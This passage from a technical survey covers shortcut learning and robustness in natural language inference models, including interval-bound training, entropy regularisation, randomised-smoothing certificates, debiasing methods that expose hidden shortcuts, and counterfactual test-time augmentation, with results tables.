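Because the bounds are cheap, Welbl and colleagues could also use them during training. They added a penalty whenever the upper bound for the correct label exceeded its probability on the intact pair:

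loss = −log p(y | x) + κ · max(0, upper bound for y − p(y | x))

The constant κ sets the strength of the penalty. Training started with one deleted word and gradually allowed more, up to the maximum length of 48.

They compared this with several alternatives. Data augmentation penalises violations on randomly shortened premises. Adversarial training searches for the worst violation, either among 512 random deletions or by beam search. In the table, a pair counts as verified if the model labels it correctly and the bounds prove that no premise deletion breaks the rule. The "none found" columns give the share of pairs that the model labels correctly and for which beam search finds no violation.

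| Training method | SNLI accuracy | SNLI verified | SNLI none found | MNLI accuracy | MNLI verified | MNLI none found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.2% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 60.0% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Data augmentation | 76.4% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 62.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Adversarial, random | 76.9% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 61.9% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.1% | 5.5% | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
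| Entropy regularisation | 77.3% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 60.7% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Interval bounds | 75.5% | 18.4% | 19.3% | 45.0% | 17.4% | 19.1% |

Training with interval bounds raised the verified share on SNLI from 2.8% to 18.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On MNLI, the verified share rose from 7.8% to 17.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points. Welbl and colleagues chose every model's settings for verified accuracy, which lowered ordinary accuracy even for the models with standard training.

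The verified share understates how well adversarial training with beam search worked on SNLI. In the exhaustive check of short SNLI inputs, the adversarially trained model was correct and free of violations on 31.9%, compared with 20.7% for the model trained with interval bounds. The bounds verified only 5.1% for the adversarially trained model because they were much looser for it. Interval training therefore makes a model easier to verify, but that model doesn't always follow the rule most often. On MNLI, the model trained with interval bounds was correct and verified on 17.4% of pairs, while the adversarially trained model was correct and free of detected violations on only 7.4%.

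Welbl and colleagues see two obstacles to using the method on BERT. The intervals get wider with every layer, and BERT has many layers. BERT also splits some words into several tokens.

### Is the rule right?

Welbl and colleagues acknowledge one exception to their rule, which is that removing a qualifying word such as "somewhat" can justifiably raise confidence. They consider such words too rare in SNLI and MNLI to matter, but the label definitions suggest that exceptions are much more common. The argument in the rest of this subsection is original analysis, not a published result.

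Given the premise "A boy is splashing in a puddle" and the hypothesis "A wet boy is splashing", a careful reader might give entailment a probability of 0.90, because the boy could be wearing waterproof clothes. Deleting "wet" leaves "A boy is splashing", and the probability should rise to nearly 1. Whenever the longer hypothesis follows from the premise, the shorter one does too, so the deletion can't make entailment less likely.

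Neutral pairs cause the same problem when the deletion is in the premise. If the premise is "A muddy dog is running" and the hypothesis is "The dog has been out in the rain", the mud is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A reader might give neutral a probability of 0.75 with the full premise and 0.90 after "muddy" is deleted.

The same reasoning, applied to each label, shows how a consistent reader's confidence can move when a deletion weakens a sentence:

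| Sentence weakened | Confidence in entailment | Confidence in neutral | Confidence in contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Falls or stays the same | Rises or stays the same | Falls or stays the same |
| Hypothesis | Rises or stays the same | Can move either way | Falls or stays the same |

The rule is right in only three of the table's six cells. The experiments deleted premise words, and for those deletions the rule is right for entailment and contradiction but wrong for neutral pairs, which make up about a third of SNLI. A pair fails if even one of its thousands of possible deletions raises confidence, so a good model would probably fail on many neutral pairs. A verified share of 100% is therefore the wrong target. Under negation, deleting a modifier strengthens the sentence, and many of the directions in the table reverse.

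The rule is also too easy to satisfy. A hypothesis-only classifier ignores the premise, so deleting words from the premise never raises its confidence, and it satisfies the rule on every pair. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier would therefore have a verified accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy, 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on matched MNLI. Both figures are far above the 18.4% and 17.4% from interval training, although the rule was meant to prevent this kind of model. On MNLI, the classifier's ordinary accuracy is also higher than that of the model trained with interval bounds.

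A better rule would apply only where confidence shouldn't rise. It would also require confidence to fall when human readers agree that the evidence is gone. This second requirement would rule out the hypothesis-only classifier, but people would have to label the shortened pairs.

### Entropy regularisation

Feng and colleagues tried a more direct way to make models less certain about fragments. They ran input reduction on every training example, collected the shortened inputs and fine-tuned the model to be unsure about them. The training maximises

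Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum runs over the intact examples *x* and rewards correct answers. The second runs over the reduced examples x̃ and uses *H*, the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all three labels have a probability of one third. For SNLI, λ was 0.001, and training alternated between two batches of intact pairs and two of reduced ones.

The average length of a reduced SNLI hypothesis rose from 1.50 to 2.20 words, while accuracy on intact pairs was almost unchanged (85.71% before and 85.72% after). "Two man is dancing on the street" had previously been reduced to "dancing". It was now reduced to "two man dancing", which still contains the reason for the contradiction.

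Human readers found the new fragments only slightly more informative. Their accuracy rose from 27.7% to 32.4% on entailment and from 60.6% to 63.9% on contradiction, but fell from 52.7% to 50.5% on neutral. They preferred the new fragments to random ones more often than before, for example in 56.9% of contradictions, up from 49.9%. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened hypotheses of the same length did not make the reduced hypotheses longer, so the effect depends on which fragments are used.

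However, equal probabilities are a questionable target for NLI. Some fragments, such as "sleeping", still support a label, but the training penalises the model for predicting that label. When a fragment contains too little information to support one, the natural answer is neutral, not an even split between the three labels.

Entropy regularisation is nearly the opposite of Hase and colleagues' Counterfactual Training, which trains the model to keep the original label when words are missing.

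### Randomised smoothing

More has been published on protection against tampering, and much of it uses *randomised smoothing*. The method makes many copies of a text, deletes random words from each and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the prediction. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with large models. According to *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023), earlier methods that calculate bounds layer by layer are limited to small networks.

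A short argument shows why random deletion gives a guarantee. Suppose each word disappears with probability ψ, and a share *p* of the copies get the label *y*. An attacker now deletes *k* words from the text. In a share ψᵏ of the original copies, those *k* words were already missing, and these copies look exactly like random copies of the attacked text. In the worst case, all the copies with other labels are among them. The share of the attacked text's copies that get label *y* is therefore at least

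1 − (1 − p) / ψᵏ

As long as this is above one half, *y* is still the most common answer. With a fixed deletion rate, the bound that Huang and colleagues derive is the same apart from a negligible term. The next table applies the formula to a 22-word NLI pair, assuming that 95% of the copies get the same label:

| Deletion rate | Words left in an average copy | Deletions the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
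| 50% | 11 | 3 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 10 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 21 |

Higher deletion rates give stronger guarantees, but only if the classifier still answers consistently. This is possible for long texts because they contain repeated cues. A review may still contain "terrible" twice after 90% of its words are deleted. An NLI model that gives the same label to 95% of two-word fragments can hardly be comparing the premise with the hypothesis, so a guarantee in the last row would suggest a shortcut.

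AdaptDel adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text so that long texts lose a larger share of their words. Its rate for a text of |x| tokens is

ψ(x) = max(minimum rate, 1 − k / |x|)

Here *k* is the number of tokens to keep on average. With *k* = 20, a 100-token text loses 80% of its tokens and a 200-token text loses 90%. The minimum rate lets short texts still get a guarantee, although Huang and colleagues note that it may reduce accuracy somewhat. A deletion changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate, so the simple argument above no longer applies exactly, and the researchers derive a more complicated bound.

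The smoothed classifier is guaranteed to give the same answer for every text within *r* edits of the input. Those edits can include insertions and substitutions, because random deletion can reduce two similar texts to the same remaining text. Huang and colleagues estimate each label's share from random copies, using 1,000 to make a prediction and 4,000 to certify it, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

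The AdaptDel experiments used RoBERTa on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, film reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with earlier smoothing methods, AdaptDel and a tuned version of it increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% and lost at most 2 points of accuracy. The typical number of texts covered by each certificate reportedly grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about ten million ways to substitute a single token, so this increase corresponds to only about five more edits.

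Text-CRS models a deletion by replacing the word's vector with zeros and then moving the zeros to the end of the text. To certify a model against deletions, it randomly blanks out words and shuffles their positions, and it has similar procedures for synonyms, reordering and insertions. Zhang and colleagues tested it with BERT and a recurrent network on news topics, product reviews and film reviews, and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7% over five kinds of attack. Huang and colleagues object that guarantees of this type apply to the word vectors and typically don't cover any given number of edits to the text itself.

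Zhang and colleagues defend against attacks including InputReduction, which removes the least important words one after another, and they count a changed answer as a failure. Feng and colleagues used the same kind of procedure to argue that models keep the same answer when they shouldn't.

These papers don't test Text-CRS or AdaptDel on NLI, where a guarantee could be harmful. If the premise describes a man with glasses and the hypothesis is "The man has no glasses", deleting "no" changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. A certificate for one deletion would guarantee that the model still predicts contradiction, which would prove that it is under-sensitive. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that the number of edits only roughly indicates whether the meaning has changed. A useful certificate for NLI would have to cover only deletions that preserve the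 label.

### Debiasing can expose another shortcut

A different approach is to stop the model from learning a known shortcut in the first place. This is called *debiasing*, and many methods begin with a weak classifier that uses only the shortcut, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. They then train the main model to rely on something else:

- **Reweighting** gives less weight to examples that the weak classifier gets right. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the example's weight before rescaling is 0.05.
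- **Product of experts** combines the two models' probabilities during training, so the main model gains little from learning what the weak one already predicts. Only the main model makes predictions afterwards.
- **Confidence regularisation** trains the main model to be less certain about examples that the weak classifier finds easy.

*When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested whether models debiased in these ways learn the actual task. Because real datasets contain unknown shortcuts, the study built six datasets, three of number sequences and three of sentence pairs, and planted two shortcuts in each. In one sentence-pair dataset, the task is to tell synonyms from antonyms, as in "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness." The known shortcut is a single word; replacing "hate" with "like" signals entailment,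 and replacing it with "love" signals the opposite. The hidden shortcut is an opening phrase that matches in both sentences when the label is entailment.

The table shows how reweighting changed BERT's results on the sentence datasets. Each dataset has two labels, so the predictions of a model that does not use a shortcut should match the shortcut's label about 50% of the time.

| Task | Agrees with known shortcut | Agrees with hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
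|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90% → 49% | 75% → 100% | 68% → 67% |
| "And" and "or" | 85% → 49% | 64% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Common-sense pronouns | 92% → 47% | 73% → 100% | 50% → 51% |

The known shortcut lost its influence, but the model relied more on the hidden one and did not get better at the task. Product of experts had a similar effect. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increased reliance on the hidden shortcut, but confidence regularisation slightly reduced it in the second and third tasks, again without improving accuracy.

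They then removed the hidden shortcut from the data to see whether the model would learn the task without it. On the common-sense task, accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% with every method. Debiasing helped on one of the easier number tasks, where reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. Debiasing seems to work when the model can learn the task but has found an easier shortcut.

These datasets are artificial and have at most two shortcuts, so results on real ones may differ. But SNLI and MNLI contain many cues, so the same substitution could easily happen there. A model debiased against negation might pass a deletion test on "not" and "nobody" while relying more heavily on hypothesis length or word overlap. After debiasing, testers should repeat the deletion test on all words, not only on the targeted cue.

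### Removing a shortcut at test time

Debiasing requires labelled training data and access to the model's weights, which most users of large language models don't have. In October 2026, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, proposed a method that leaves the model unchanged. It rewrites the input once for every possible value of the shortcut, runs the model on each version and averages the predictions:

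f(x) = Σ wₛ · M(x rewritten with shortcut value s)

Here *M* is the model's probability for one of two labels, and the weights *w* add up to 1. If the shortcut is a person's gender, for example, the method averages over a male and a female version of the same biography.

Averaging works because, under the paper's assumptions, the shortcut shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount in every text. Averaging with any fixed weights therefore ranks the texts in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut, though the probabilities may still be too high or too low. Matton and colleagues also describe weights based on the probability the model assigns to each version, and a procedure called Select-CTTA that chooses between these and equal weights.

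They tested six models with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. In the first task, the models judged whether a maths solution was correct, and the shortcut was a user's stated opinion of it. In the second, they had to tell attorneys from paralegals, and the shortcut was gender. The test data reversed the association between shortcut and label, so a model that followed the shortcut would do worse than chance. The scores are AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

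| Task and model | No correction | Select-CTTA | Model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupation, fine-tuned with the shortcut | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Maths, not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, not fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

The fine-tuned rows are for models that learned to predict both the text and the label. Simply deleting the user's opinion ranked the maths solutions about as well as Select-CTTA did, with an AUC of 0.619 for the models without fine-tuning. But the probabilities were much less accurate, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.363 after deletion and 0.152 with Select-CTTA.

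Matton and colleagues did not test NLI, and their method would be hard to apply to many NLI shortcuts. The user has to know the shortcut in advance, and an editor has to change it without changing anything relevant to the label. This edit is easy when the shortcut is an opinion added to the end of a maths problem. In "The man is sleeping", the cue "sleeping" is also part of the claim, so replacing it changes what the model has to judge. Negation is sometimes easier to reword. Hypothesis length is probably the shortcut best suited to the method, because an editor can often lengthen or shorten a sentence without changing its meaning.
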